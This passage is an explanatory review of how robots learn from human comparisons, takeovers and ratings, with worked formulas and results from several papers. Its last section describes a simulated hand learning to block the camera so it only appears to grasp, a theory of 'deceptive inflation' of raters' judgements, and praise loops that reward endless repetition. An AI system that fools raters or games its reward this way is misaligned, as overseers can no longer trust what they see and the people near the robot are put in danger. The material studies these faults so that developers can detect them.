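The researchers also found that trainers have to keep answering questions while the robot learns. When trainers gave all their answers at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. A robot can have the same problem if practice leads it to movements unlike any the trainers have compared.

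*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) makes two changes to get more information from each answer. One is to let the robot explore before trainers compare any clips, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. An untrained robot twitches at random, so answers about its early clips carry little information. After exploring, the robot produces more varied and coherent behaviour for trainers to compare.

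PEBBLE's other change is to reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that rely on fresh practice, because the reward model keeps changing and old scores go out of date. PEBBLE stores all the robot's experience and recalculates every score whenever it refits the reward model. For example, if a blade-first handover scored 3 under an early model and −1 under a later one, the policy could learn from the new score without the robot repeating the movement. A bad batch of labels can therefore change the scores of everything the robot has done, including experience from before those labels arrived.

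*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests by some of the same researchers, compared PEBBLE with an updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially those in which a simulated arm had to handle objects, but both methods often did poorly when the labels contained mistakes. The trainers in these tests were programs, so the results don't show how tired or distracted people would affect either method.

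### Comparisons on real robots

A simulated robot can practise against a reward model for thousands of hours, but a real arm can't. In addition, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that "which is better?" is a poor question about a long task. In their example, a robot plates a slice of toast. In one attempt, it uses its gripper fingers instead of a spatula, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Trainers will disagree about which attempt is better overall, though they could all easily say which was cleaner.

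In their method, trainers therefore compare two full recordings on several separate qualities, such as speed, hygiene and smoothness. For the toast, trainers typed in 41 different names for qualities. They compared 295 pairs and gave about 1,477 judgements, or five per pair. For the other tasks, the researchers mostly chose the qualities in advance. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as part of its input. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each quality separately, so the same recording can score well on speed and badly on hygiene.

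Torne and colleagues trained an existing VLA to copy all the recordings, good and bad, with each recording's scores written into the prompt, rather than having the robot practise against these scores in the usual way. In use, the operator asks for high scores, much as operators did with the rated recordings in π0.7. The robot then makes new attempts, trainers compare them, and the cycle repeats. On a task that involved folding shorts, trainers shifted over these rounds from judging whether each fold had happened at all to judging wrinkles and alignment.

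They tested four tasks on a real arm, with 20 attempts per method. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Pairs compared by quality | Behaviour cloning | One overall preference | Preferences by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 33% | 19% | 81% |
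| Average | | 31% | 34% | 75% |

Training on overall preferences improved on cloning by only three percentage points on average, and a shortage of labels was not the cause. The researchers collected between 800 and 1,625 preferences per task. This roughly matched the number of separate judgements in the other version, except on the shorts task, where a full match would have cost too much. The best alternative, which added the robot's own successful attempts to the cloning data, reached 37%.

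The cube task favours the new method because it tests whether an operator can ask for a particular bowl, which a single overall preference cannot express. Without that task, the averages are 73% for preferences by quality and 39% for overall preferences, which is still a large difference. On a simulated task that involved moving two objects, the results were 84% and 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. The method seems most useful when an attempt can be good in some ways and bad in others.

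When comparing knife handovers, a trainer could mark a slow, handle-first one as better for blade direction but worse for speed, so the reward model wouldn't have to infer which quality had mattered. Torne and colleagues mention pointing a knife at someone as behaviour that a good reward should discourage. But separate scores protect against this only if someone chooses to score blade direction. The scores in their example prompts cover qualities such as plating, wrinkles and damage, and none concerns a person nearby. The prompts also let an operator request a low score, which helps when the operator wants a different bowl. If blade direction were scored, though, an operator who mistyped the number could accidentally request a blade-first handover.

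Detailed ratings can also improve a real robot. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) first used behaviour cloning to teach an arm to peel fruit and vegetables. One expert then labelled the thickness of the peel every half second, choosing from six categories, and gave each attempt an overall score for qualities such as smoothness. The team fitted a reward model to these ratings and trained a small extra network to correct the cloned movements, giving the most weight to highly rated moments. Success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes, but with only five trials each, that is two more successes on apples and one more on potatoes. The average quality score is slightly more informative. It rose from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 on potatoes.

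Some variants made the robot worse than it was before tuning. When the researchers used only the overall scores, it failed all five apple trials. When they reduced the ratings to good or bad, it failed every apple and potato trial. The expert had applied the same rubric throughout, so honest ratings can ruin a skill if they are too coarse for the task. A company that tunes a robot on ratings would be wise to keep the earlier policy as a backup.

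Other recent methods drop the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from language models, adjusts the policy directly so that the preferred behaviour becomes more likely and the rejected behaviour less likely, compared with the policy before tuning. This removes a training stage, but it leaves engineers without a separate reward model to test on knife handovers before the robot learns from it.

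The preferences don't always come from people. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) lists robotics projects that get them from other models or by ranking attempts by a calculated score. *NORA-1.5* (2025) applies DPO to a VLA using preferences generated from two automatic measures. One uses a world model, a network that predicts an action's results, to estimate whether the action leads towards the goal. The other measures how far the action is from an expert's. Tuning on these preferences improved results on two sets of simulated tasks. A robot described as "preference-tuned" may therefore have been trained without any person comparing its behaviour.

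Researchers also disagree about whether comparisons are practical outside simulation. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises an earlier method, GRAPE, for needing pairs of attempts under the same conditions. It calls this infeasible in the real world and uses human takeovers instead. The objection is reasonable for methods that need matched pairs, but not all comparison methods do. Torne and colleagues got useful labels even though they varied the objects' starting positions between attempts, and Christiano and colleagues compared clips that generally began in different states. A reward model can handle such differences because it scores each recording separately.

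### Choosing clips, pairs and answers

Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time just to understand what a clip showed, so very short clips were an inefficient use of their time. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Single frames worked much worse than clips, and far more comparisons would have been needed to get the same results.

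Torne and colleagues showed complete attempts because short clips from different stages of a long task are hard to compare. A one-second clip of a knife handover might end before anyone can see where the blade finishes, so showing the whole handover makes sense. But in a ten-minute recording of a robot cooking, a trainer could easily miss one second in which the blade swings past someone. Short clips of the moments when a person is close would be a sensible addition.

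The choice of pairs matters because many answers are predictable. If the reward model already gives the handle a 99% chance of winning, a trainer's confirmation adds almost no information. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. PEBBLE can also select pairs for which a model's prediction is near 50%. These rules aren't reliably better than picking at random, and on some tasks choosing by disagreement made the results worse.

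There is also a safety reason to include some random pairs. Suppose every reward model has wrongly learned to give a fast, blade-first handover a high score. Their predictions will be similar and won't be close to 50%, so neither rule will select that handover for a trainer to review, but random selection might.

Trainers also need a way to answer when neither clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equal, which sets $y$ to 0.5 in the loss and pulls the two rewards together. If people said they couldn't compare the clips, the program discarded the pair. In *B-Pref*, a simulated four-legged robot learned better from a trainer that could call similar clips equal, or skip pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour, than from one that always picked the true winner. Forcing people to choose can therefore make the robot learn less well,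 even if it produces more labels. Torne and colleagues let trainers mark two attempts as equivalent but dropped those labels, losing the information that the attempts deserve similar scores.

None of these answers works well when both clips are dangerous. If a trainer compares a fast blade-first handover with a slow one, choosing the slow one raises its reward relative to the fast one. Calling them equal only pulls their rewards together, and skipping the pair records nothing. A rating could mark both as unacceptable. With comparisons, the reward model learns that both are unacceptable only if the trainer also sees a safe handover and prefers it to each of them.

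## Training a robot from interventions and corrections

A trainer who watches the robot practise can take over the controls before a dangerous movement causes harm and show the robot what to do instead. A trainer can't do this when comparing recordings, because the robot has already made the movements being judged.

Takeovers also give the robot examples of how to get out of trouble, which most demonstrations lack. DAgger, a method from 2011, provided such examples by letting the robot act and asking an expert what they would have done in every situation it reached. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) object that this is demanding for the expert and covers many situations that a good robot would never get into. In HG-DAgger, a later version of DAgger, the person decides when to take over, and the robot copies only what the person did.

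### One training cycle

*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full training cycle for a two-armed robot. In one task, the robot has to put a phone into a tightly fitting container and close the lid.

The researchers started with π0.5, an openly available VLA from Physical Intelligence, and fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations, because a robot can learn little from reinforcement learning if it never succeeds. The resulting policy packed the phone in 5% of trials. They then let the robot practise while an operator with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers watched.

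If the robot is about to drop or damage the phone, the operator takes over, and the program labels the robot's part of the attempt as a failure. The operator then steers the arms until the phone is packed. If nobody could fix the mistake, the operator ends the attempt and starts again. The program stores the failed part, the operator's correction and any attempts the robot completed alone. A round of practice ends after 50 successful recordings. The reward has the same form as in Amin and colleagues' system: minus 1 for each step, 0 for success and a large penalty for failure.

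Next, the program updates its estimate of how good each movement is. It works with chunks of 50 actions, or about 1.7 seconds of movement. For a chunk that starts at step $t$, a network called the critic learns to predict

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^h\, Q(s_{t+h}, \mathbf{a}')$$

Here $h$ is the length of the chunk, $Q$ is the critic's current estimate, and $\mathbf{a}'$ is a chunk that the current policy would choose next. If the attempt ends during the chunk, the program drops the last term. With a discount factor of 0.99, 50 steps at −1 each add up to −39.5. If the critic's estimate for the next chunk is −20, the target is −39.5 + 0.605 × (−20), or about −51.6.

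The term $\mathbf{a}'$ matters because the recordings include actions by several earlier policies and by the operator. Suppose the operator once stepped in when a knife was at an awkward angle, and the recording ended well. A critic that averaged past outcomes would give that angle a fairly high value, even if the robot would drop the knife from there. Yang and colleagues' critic estimates what the current policy would do next, so it can give the angle a low value.

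Critics tend to overrate unfamiliar actions, so the researchers trained two and used the lower estimate. The robot then had a 70% success rate on objects it had never handled, compared with 45% when they averaged the two estimates.

Finally, the program retrains the policy to copy the stored chunks, giving each one the weight

$$w = \exp\!\big(\mathrm{clip}(A/\beta,\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon)\big)$$

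$A$ is the critic's estimate of the chunk's advantage over what the current policy would do. The clip function keeps $A/\beta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so that no single recording dominates. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5. Before clipping, an advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of 2.7 and one of −0.5 gives 0.37, so the program copies the better chunk about seven times as strongly as the worse one. The weight never reaches zero, so even a bad movement has some influence.

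The robot then practises with the new policy, and the cycle repeats. Over five rounds, success at packing the phone rose from 5% to 10%, 15%, 45%, 65% and 80%. The table compares the final policies with two alternatives on all four tasks, with 60 trials of each.

| Task | Cloned policy | Copying only successful data (DAgger) | Weighting by past outcomes (AWR) | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 5% | 43% | 65% | 80% |
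| Folding laundry | 15% | 43% | 52% | 59% |
| Sorting products | 5% | 82% | 80% | 87% |
| Placing phone accessories | 10% | 55% | 80% | 95% |

ALOE clearly leads on the two phone tasks. On sorting, its lead of five percentage points over DAgger could be due to chance in 60 trials.

The researchers also ran their own version of RECAP, the method behind Amin and colleagues' π\*0.6, on the accessories task, where it succeeded 70% of the time. Both methods learn from practice and takeovers, but RECAP estimates values from past outcomes and treats every human movement as good. The result is weak evidence of how well Physical Intelligence's own system would do.

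Yang and colleagues don't give the operator's hours, but they report that the human share of recorded frames on the accessories task fell from 81.2% to 6.0%. Each round needed around 100 successful recordings of about 80 seconds each, or at least 2.2 hours in total. If those percentages apply to single rounds, the operator steered for roughly 1.8 hours in the first round and eight minutes in the last, but still had to watch the robot the rest of the time.

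### What a takeover means

Methods differ in how they use a takeover. DAgger and HG-DAgger train the robot to copy what the operator does. This helps when the robot starts out badly, as it did on Yang and colleagues' sorting task, but it can make a competent robot worse. In *BEE* (2026), Zhao, Yan and colleagues started with a policy that plugged in a phone charger in 90% of trials, and copying an operator's corrections reduced this to 63%. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), by Dong, Hung and colleagues, a robot potted a pool ball in 23 of 30 trials before HG-DAgger training and in 14 of 30 afterwards. Copying doesn't use a reward, so the robot is trained to imitate clumsy rescues as well as skilful ones.

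Spencer and colleagues also treat a takeover as evidence that the state just before it was bad. In their example, a learner drives a rally car and an expert takes over when the car starts to skid off the track. The expert's driving shows how to recover, and the timing of the takeover shows that the edge of the track is a bad place to be. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, also treats the expert's inaction as evidence that the car's state and action are good enough. It turns both kinds of evidence into constraints on the learned values, so the program learns the boundary between "good enough" and "bad". In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute.

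That minute doesn't include the time the expert spent watching, and the method depends heavily on the expert's attention. TAMER learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, but Expert Intervention Learning treats a lack of intervention as approval. If a trainer looks away while a robot waves a knife, the program records the waving as good enough.

Zhao and colleagues use takeovers to limit how far the policy may stray from what a person would do. Their VLA stays fixed and proposes a movement, and a small extra network adjusts it. When the operator takes over, the program stores both the VLA's proposal and the operator's correction. A correction model learns to predict how a person would change a proposal, and how much such corrections vary in each part of the movement. The program then trains the small network to earn more reward, subject to the limit

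$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_j - \hat{a}_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2 \le \varepsilon$$

The movement has $D$ components, such as the position of one joint at one moment. For component $j$, $a_j$ is the robot's planned action, $\hat{a}_j$ is the predicted human correction, and $\sigma_j$ is the predicted spread of the corrections. On the charger task, the limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.3.

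Human corrections varied about three times as much for some of the arm's seven joints as for others. Because the formula squares deviations, the same deviation from the human correction counts about nine times as much for the most consistent joint as for the most variable one. The robot therefore has to stay close to the corrections people make consistently, but has more freedom to find something better where their corrections vary.

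The limit influences what the robot learns but doesn't physically stop it. During training, the share of cases that violated the limit settled well above zero, because new corrections kept adding situations in which the policy disagreed with the person. Consistent corrections can also be wrong. If an operator always turns the knife so the blade faces the receiver, the predicted spread will be small and the program will train the robot to follow that habit closely.

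Zhao and colleagues ran three rounds of 20 trials on each of four tasks, three real and one simulated. Of the two rival methods, RLT also uses takeovers, but it replaces the VLA's stored proposal with the human action. DSRL steers a fixed VLA by changing the random input it starts from, and it can't use takeovers.

| Task | Before practice | RLT | DSRL | BEE | Steps under human control while training BEE |
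|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 13.3% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 90.0% | 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 91.2% | 30.5% |

The 91.2% average needs some qualification because the researchers counted only the final, delicate phase of the charger and cloth tasks. Earlier failures would not have affected those scores. Of the real tasks, they scored the whole job only for the snack packet, where the improvement from 0% to 85% is impressive. RLT also reached 96.7% on the charger with roughly three times as much practice, so BEE's advantage on that task was mostly that it learned faster.

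For each real-world task, the researchers first trained a starting policy to imitate between 200 and 900 demonstrations. They then used about 20 episodes of corrections, recorded in advance, and 70 episodes of practice. If each attempt at the snack task lasted 30 to 60 seconds, the practice took 35 to 70 minutes, and the operator steered for about 6 to 12 of those minutes.

### Faster practice with a pretrained model

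An earlier system, HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues, 2024), used demonstrations, practice and takeovers to train small policies from scratch, without a VLA. Dong and colleagues credit the system with highly reliable results on jobs such as assembling motherboards and IKEA furniture.

HIL-SERL did much worse when other groups ran it on their own tasks. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it averaged 5.5 successes out of 30 across four tasks. With extra training, it went from 0 to 27 successes on picking up a cube, and from 1 to 13 on the pool shot. Zhao and colleagues tried it on the snack and bowl tasks, where it never succeeded and the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. These tests don't contradict the original results, because Dong and colleagues varied the starting positions much more, and Zhao and colleagues gave a policy that was learning from scratch only a few dozen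 attempts at long tasks.

EXPO-FT starts from a VLA instead. The researchers first collected 10 to 40 demonstrations per task and trained the VLA to copy them until the robot succeeded at least about 40% of the time. During practice, the VLA generates eight movements, a small network produces an edited version of each, and the robot carries out whichever of the 16 the critic rates highest. An operator can override any part of a movement with a SpaceMouse, a desktop 3D mouse, and the program saves the corrected version. Unlike BEE, EXPO-FT also keeps training the VLA itself.

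The eight tasks included flipping a plastic egg, hanging string lights, scooping sweets and pushing a flower into a bottle. The cloned policies averaged 20.5 successes out of 30, HG-DAgger averaged 22.1, and EXPO-FT scored 30 out of 30 on every task. Practice averaged 19.1 minutes per task. That figure roughly matches the number of actions the robot took, so it seems to leave out the time people spent resetting the scene. Operator takeovers were most frequent early in training and fell to zero as the robot learned.

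A perfect score in 30 trials doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. A robot that failed 9.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 30 trials without failing. That failure rate may be acceptable when the object is a plastic egg, but a robot that handed over a knife 30 times without injuring anyone could still be far too dangerous to use.

In follow-up tests with the cube and the egg, versions with half as many takeovers, or none, also reached 30 out of 30, but they needed much more practice. The operator therefore sped up learning on these tasks but wasn't essential. The robot could drop a cube or an egg hundreds of times without hurting anyone, but if it were learning to hand over knives, an operator might need to prevent even the first mistake.

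### Awkward takeovers

Taking over a robot arm with a simple gripper is fairly easy, but a humanoid robot with many-jointed hands is much harder to control. *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a two-person procedure. A supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. An operator in motion-capture equipment looks through a headset and copies the robot's posture as closely as possible. The supervisor then gives the operator control.

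Even skilled operators don't match the robot's posture exactly, and they can't feel what it touches. They often hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time getting used to the robot's position. The policy trained with HG-DAgger copied all of this, so it was often hesitant. It also did worse on both test tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

The researchers therefore divided each recording into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator gets their bearings, and a recovery stage in which they make steady progress. The reward at step $t$ is

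$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the task ends in success} \\ -500 & \text{if the robot's own attempt ends in failure} \\ -500 & \text{at the end of the adaptation stage} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The penalty after adaptation lowers the value of the states before it, including those during the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling. No such penalty follows the recovery, so its states get higher values.

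The same near-failure might lead to a smooth recovery in one recording and a clumsy one in another, so a value function that learned the average outcome would underrate how well the robot could do from there. During fine-tuning, the program therefore weights errors by 0.7 when the outcome was better than predicted and by 0.3 when it was worse. If half the recordings from some state score −100 and the other half −300, the value function learns −160 rather than the average of −200.

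The program then scores each stretch of 16 steps by the reward collected plus the change in value:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+15} r_i + V(s_{t+16}) - V(s_t)$$

If an operator hovers for 16 steps and the value stays at −160, the stretch scores −16. If they grip the object in those steps and the value rises to −130, it scores 14. The program labels the top 30% of stretches as positive and the rest as negative, then trains the policy on all the labelled stretches. When the robot works, the program steers it towards the positive movements and away from the negative ones. This lets the program learn from the useful part of a takeover without treating the fumbling as expert behaviour.

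Because the value function doesn't take the robot's actions as input, the researchers could also train it on videos of people doing the tasks. They recorded 180 videos per task, half of them showing failures. Without these videos, the value function overrated a whiteboard that the robot had only partly wiped.

Over three rounds, success at erasing marks from a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80% in 20 trials, and success at putting bread into a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7% in 30 trials. The cloned policies had started from 225 demonstrations for the whiteboard and 220 for the toaster. The three rounds added 232 whiteboard recordings and 270 toaster recordings. People were in control for 25.5% of the time in the added whiteboard recordings and 4.5% in the toaster ones, partly because the toaster supervisor usually let the robot try three to five times before stepping in.

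The researchers also tested applying the penalty at the moment of takeover instead of at the end of adaptation, which reduced success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%. Both versions used a longer planning horizon than the main system. The difference is only three successes in 20 trials, so the evidence is weak, but the explanation is plausible. An early penalty leaves the fumbling in the recovery stage, where the optimistic value function might treat it as part of a good rescue.

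Sorting by progress also has a safety drawback. Every step carries a penalty of 1, so the program can't easily distinguish hesitation from caution. If an operator holds a knife still until a child has moved out of the way, the program counts those seconds as wasted time unless the value function has learned that continuing would have been worse. Neither the whiteboard nor the toaster task tested this.

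### How much weight one operator carries

Takeovers usually make up a small share of the data by the time a robot works fairly well, but some programs use them much more often than the robot's own steps. Suppose human steps make up a share $p$ of everything stored, and the program draws a share $q$ of each training batch from them. It then uses each human step

$$\frac{q/p}{(1-q)/(1-p)}$$

times as often as each robot step. If the program picks steps at random, $q$ equals $p$ and the ratio is 1. If 5% of the steps are human but they fill half of every batch, the ratio is 19. In a batch of 256, that means 128 human steps instead of about 13. At 1%, the ratio would be 99, so each correction counts for more when corrections are rare.

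Sampling interventions more often is sensible because they contain movements that the robot would rarely find by itself and that random sampling would seldom select. But it also means the robot trains more often on the operator's bad habits.

BEE uses this sampling scheme, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to HIL-SERL. Half of each batch comes from a store of human corrections, and half from a store of all the practice, including those corrections. If people controlled 5% of the steps, each human step would therefore be drawn 21 times as often as each of the robot's own. On the charger task, people controlled 12.2% of the steps, which gives a ratio of about 9. The true ratio is lower because corrections recorded in advance take up part of the human half. Either way, human control accounts for about 56% of an average batch by the end of practice. The correction model, which sets the limit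 on the policy, learns from human steps alone. Zhao and colleagues list training with several operators as future work, so much of this human data may reflect one person's habits.

Other systems don't appear to reserve half of each batch for takeovers. Yang and colleagues draw batches from everything they have stored and weight each chunk by its advantage. Dong and colleagues keep demonstrations, practice and takeovers in a single store, and *ROVE* doesn't specify a share for human data.

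A program can also favour human data through its labels. Yang and colleagues' version of RECAP labels every human step as positive, but only the top 10% of the robot's own steps. If 5% of the data is human, those steps make up about 34% of the positive examples, which the robot imitates when it works. *ROVE* removes this advantage by labelling an operator's movement as positive only if its value function scores the movement highly enough.

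New recordings can have even more influence on training. In *HIL-UMI* (2026), by Han, Zeng and colleagues, people demonstrate tasks with a hand-held gripper instead of taking over a robot. The program compares their movements with what the current policy would have done, and prompts them to record more where the two disagree. Half of each training mix comes from the latest round, and all of the new recordings count as positive. For stacking cubes, a round added no more than 2,500 frames, or about 83 seconds. At the reported batch size and number of updates, the program used each of those frames at least 128 times on average. The robot's score rose from 84 out of 100 to 86 after one round and 100 after three, with ten trials of each policy. The three rounds added at most about four minutes of recordings, so a small amount of good data can be very effective.

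The same arithmetic applies to bad data, whether the operator is careless or malicious. Suppose people control a knife robot for 5% of its recorded steps, and a fifth of those steps come from blade-first handovers. The blade-first steps are only 1% of the data, but if human steps fill half of every batch, they make up 10% of what the robot trains on. A critic might reduce their influence, but only if the reward is lower for a blade-first handover than for a handle-first one.

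## How well-meaning trainers teach harmful behaviour

Honest, careful trainers can still teach a robot to behave dangerously. The learning program may misread their praise, the recording they judge may not show the danger, or they may press the wrong button. They may also agree on behaviour that isn't safe. A developer can look for different signs of each fault, but some of these signs don't appear in the ratings.

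### Praise as a message and praise as a reward

People who praise a dog for each correct step usually mean "that was right". But for a program that maximises total reward, each instance of praise adds to the total, so if it can undo a step and repeat it, it can collect the praise again.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested which of these two learners people have in mind when they teach. Participants saw a grid of nine tiles with a virtual dog in the bottom left corner. The correct route went up two tiles, then right two tiles into a house. The four tiles at the bottom right were a garden, which the dog had to avoid. In one experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take a single step and responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise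 (0.5), to a few treats (1).

The dog can walk a lap on the grid that never reaches the house. It goes up twice and right once, then down through two garden tiles and left to where it started. Someone who praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one gives four praises and two scoldings per lap, because leaving the garden counts as correct. The participants' responses to these six steps added up to +1.20 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), a first report of the experiment, found that 36 of the 39 participants gave the lap a positive total. A learner that maximised its total reward would therefore have a reason to keep repeating the lap. Thirty-five participants also said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they didn't think dogs were indifferent to such totals.

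People reduce their praise as a learner improves, but slowly. In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that followed a script and seemed to improve over eight days. When it walked the lap on the last day, 24 people still gave it positive total feedback. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the lap. The average total was then 0.19, which is not clearly different from zero, but people still praised the correct steps that came before the house.

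The trainers were online volunteers teaching cartoon dogs on a tiny grid, but the problem also appeared when the dogs really learned from the feedback. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recount in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* that people failed to teach this route to simple reward-maximising programs, which often found the loops instead.

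A robot learning to hand over a knife could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the trainer gives +1 when it turns the handle towards the person, −0.5 when it turns the handle away again, and +5 when it completes the handover. With a discount factor $\gamma$, turning the knife back and forth forever is worth

$$\frac{1 - 0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

while turning it once and handing it over is worth $1 + 5\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the loop is worth 25.4 and the handover 5.95, so training favours a robot that stands next to someone and keeps swinging a knife round. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the loop is worth 1 and the handover 3.5, and the problem disappears.

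Chuang and colleagues found the same pattern in people's teaching. They had 791 people train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles. The participants taught fairly efficiently when the learner gave little weight to future rewards (a low discount factor) and updated its estimates quickly, but they still did worse than the best possible teacher, who would need 11 steps on average. However, a low discount factor is a poor general remedy, because a robot that gives little weight to future rewards also gives little weight to an injury several seconds away.

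TAMER avoids the loop because it uses only the predicted rating of the next action, and COACH avoids it by treating a rating as a judgement of the action relative to the robot's current behaviour. A developer who wants to keep an ordinary reward-maximising program can subtract reward for every step, as Amin and colleagues did, so that going in circles always lowers the total. The developer can also make the penalty for undoing a step at least as large as the reward for doing it, which in the knife example means changing −0.5 to −1.

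Developers can recognise a praise loop when total praise per attempt keeps rising while the share of completed attempts stalls or falls. Attempts also tend to run until the time limit. A developer who plots only the reward would think training was going well.

### Judging what the camera shows

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn, from people's comparisons of short clips, to grasp an object. Instead, the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters answered honestly, but from that angle they couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

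A robot can learn to fake a grasp even if nothing in the training program aims at deception. Some early clips happen to show the hand between the camera and the object, raters prefer them, and the reward model learns to score that view highly. The robot then produces that view more often as it practises. It is likely to find the false grasp first because blocking the camera takes only one movement, while a real grasp takes precise control of several fingers.

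Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a theory of raters who see only part of what happens. They assume that a rater who sees an observation $o$ judges it by the average return of all the attempts that could have produced it:

$$\hat{R}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) \mid o\big]$$

Suppose the robot's hand hides the knife from the camera, and raters believe that nine in ten handovers that look like this are handle first. If a handle-first handover has a true return of 10 and a blade-first one has −50, the raters' estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50), or 4. A blade-first handover therefore gets 4 when the hand hides the knife, instead of the −50 it would get in full view. Training rewards the robot for hiding the blade, even though the receiver is in just as much danger. As the robot hides the blade more often, the share of these handovers that are handle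 first falls below nine in ten, and the raters' belief becomes wrong.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes raters overestimate its behaviour more than they otherwise would. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy gives up some true return to make its good behaviour easier to see. For example, a robot might hold the knife up to the camera to show which way the handle points before turning to the receiver, which wastes time and adds a swing of the blade. Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if the policy that scores best with such raters is not truly the best, it has at least one of these faults relative to the best policy.

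The theory assumes that raters reason consistently about what they can't see, but real raters may not think about it at all. A tired rater who believes every apparent grasp is real would reward the false grasp even more.

A developer needs a measurement the raters don't have to notice this fault, such as a second camera or a force sensor in the gripper. If raters call 90% of grasps successful but the sensor registers a firm hold in only 60%, the robot is probably learning to look successful. The developer can also check whether highly rated clips increasingly show the hand or arm blocking the view. Giving raters the second camera's recording would help too, although the robot might then learn a pose that misleads them from both angles.

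### Wrong answers

Trainers also give answers they don't mean. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues simulated this with six artificial teachers who all knew the true reward. One always picked the better clip. Another picked the better clip but flipped its answer 10% of the time. Two could skip a pair or call it equal. The last two followed a modified version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta \sum_{t} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^A_t\big)}{\exp\!\big(\beta \sum_{t} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^A_t\big) + \exp\!\big(\beta \sum_{t} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^B_t\big)}$$

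The rewards at step $t$ of the two clips are $r^A_t$ and $r^B_t$, and each clip has $H$ steps. $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. The teacher answers at random when $\beta$ is zero and approaches perfect reliability as $\beta$ grows. The inconsistent teacher had a $\beta$ of 1, so it made most of its errors on clips with similar rewards. The short-sighted teacher had a $\gamma$ of 0.9, which gives the end of the clip more weight than the beginning.

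The four tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button with a robot arm and sweeping an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues scored the walking tasks by dividing the robot's true return by the return that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward, and they scored the arm tasks by success rate. Both learning methods did fairly well with correct answers but often badly when the teacher flipped answers or chose inconsistently, though the size of the drop varied between tasks. The researchers also tried softening the labels from 0 and 1 to 0.05 and 0.95, to make the reward model rely slightly less on each answer, but this barely helped on the two-legged task.

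One wrong answer in ten does so much damage because a robot rarely gets enough answers about the same thing for the correct ones to outweigh it. When a teacher answers many times about one pair of clips and flips 10% of the answers, the reward model still learns to score the better clip higher, by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. But in one test of the two-legged robot, the teacher gave at most 500 answers, of which about 50 would have been wrong. If only one of those comparisons shows a knife near someone's hand, there is a 10% chance that the reward model learns the wrong lesson from it. With five such comparisons, the chance that most of them are wrong falls below 1%. Random mistakes are therefore most dangerous in rare situations, which is where many serious accidents happen.

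A short-sighted teacher's errors are more consistent. On the walking tasks, clips lasted 50 steps. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the teacher gives the first step a weight of $0.9^{49}$, about 1/175 of the last step's weight. The last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. Such a teacher will give little weight to a knife waved at the receiver early in a clip, and asking it again will not change the answer.

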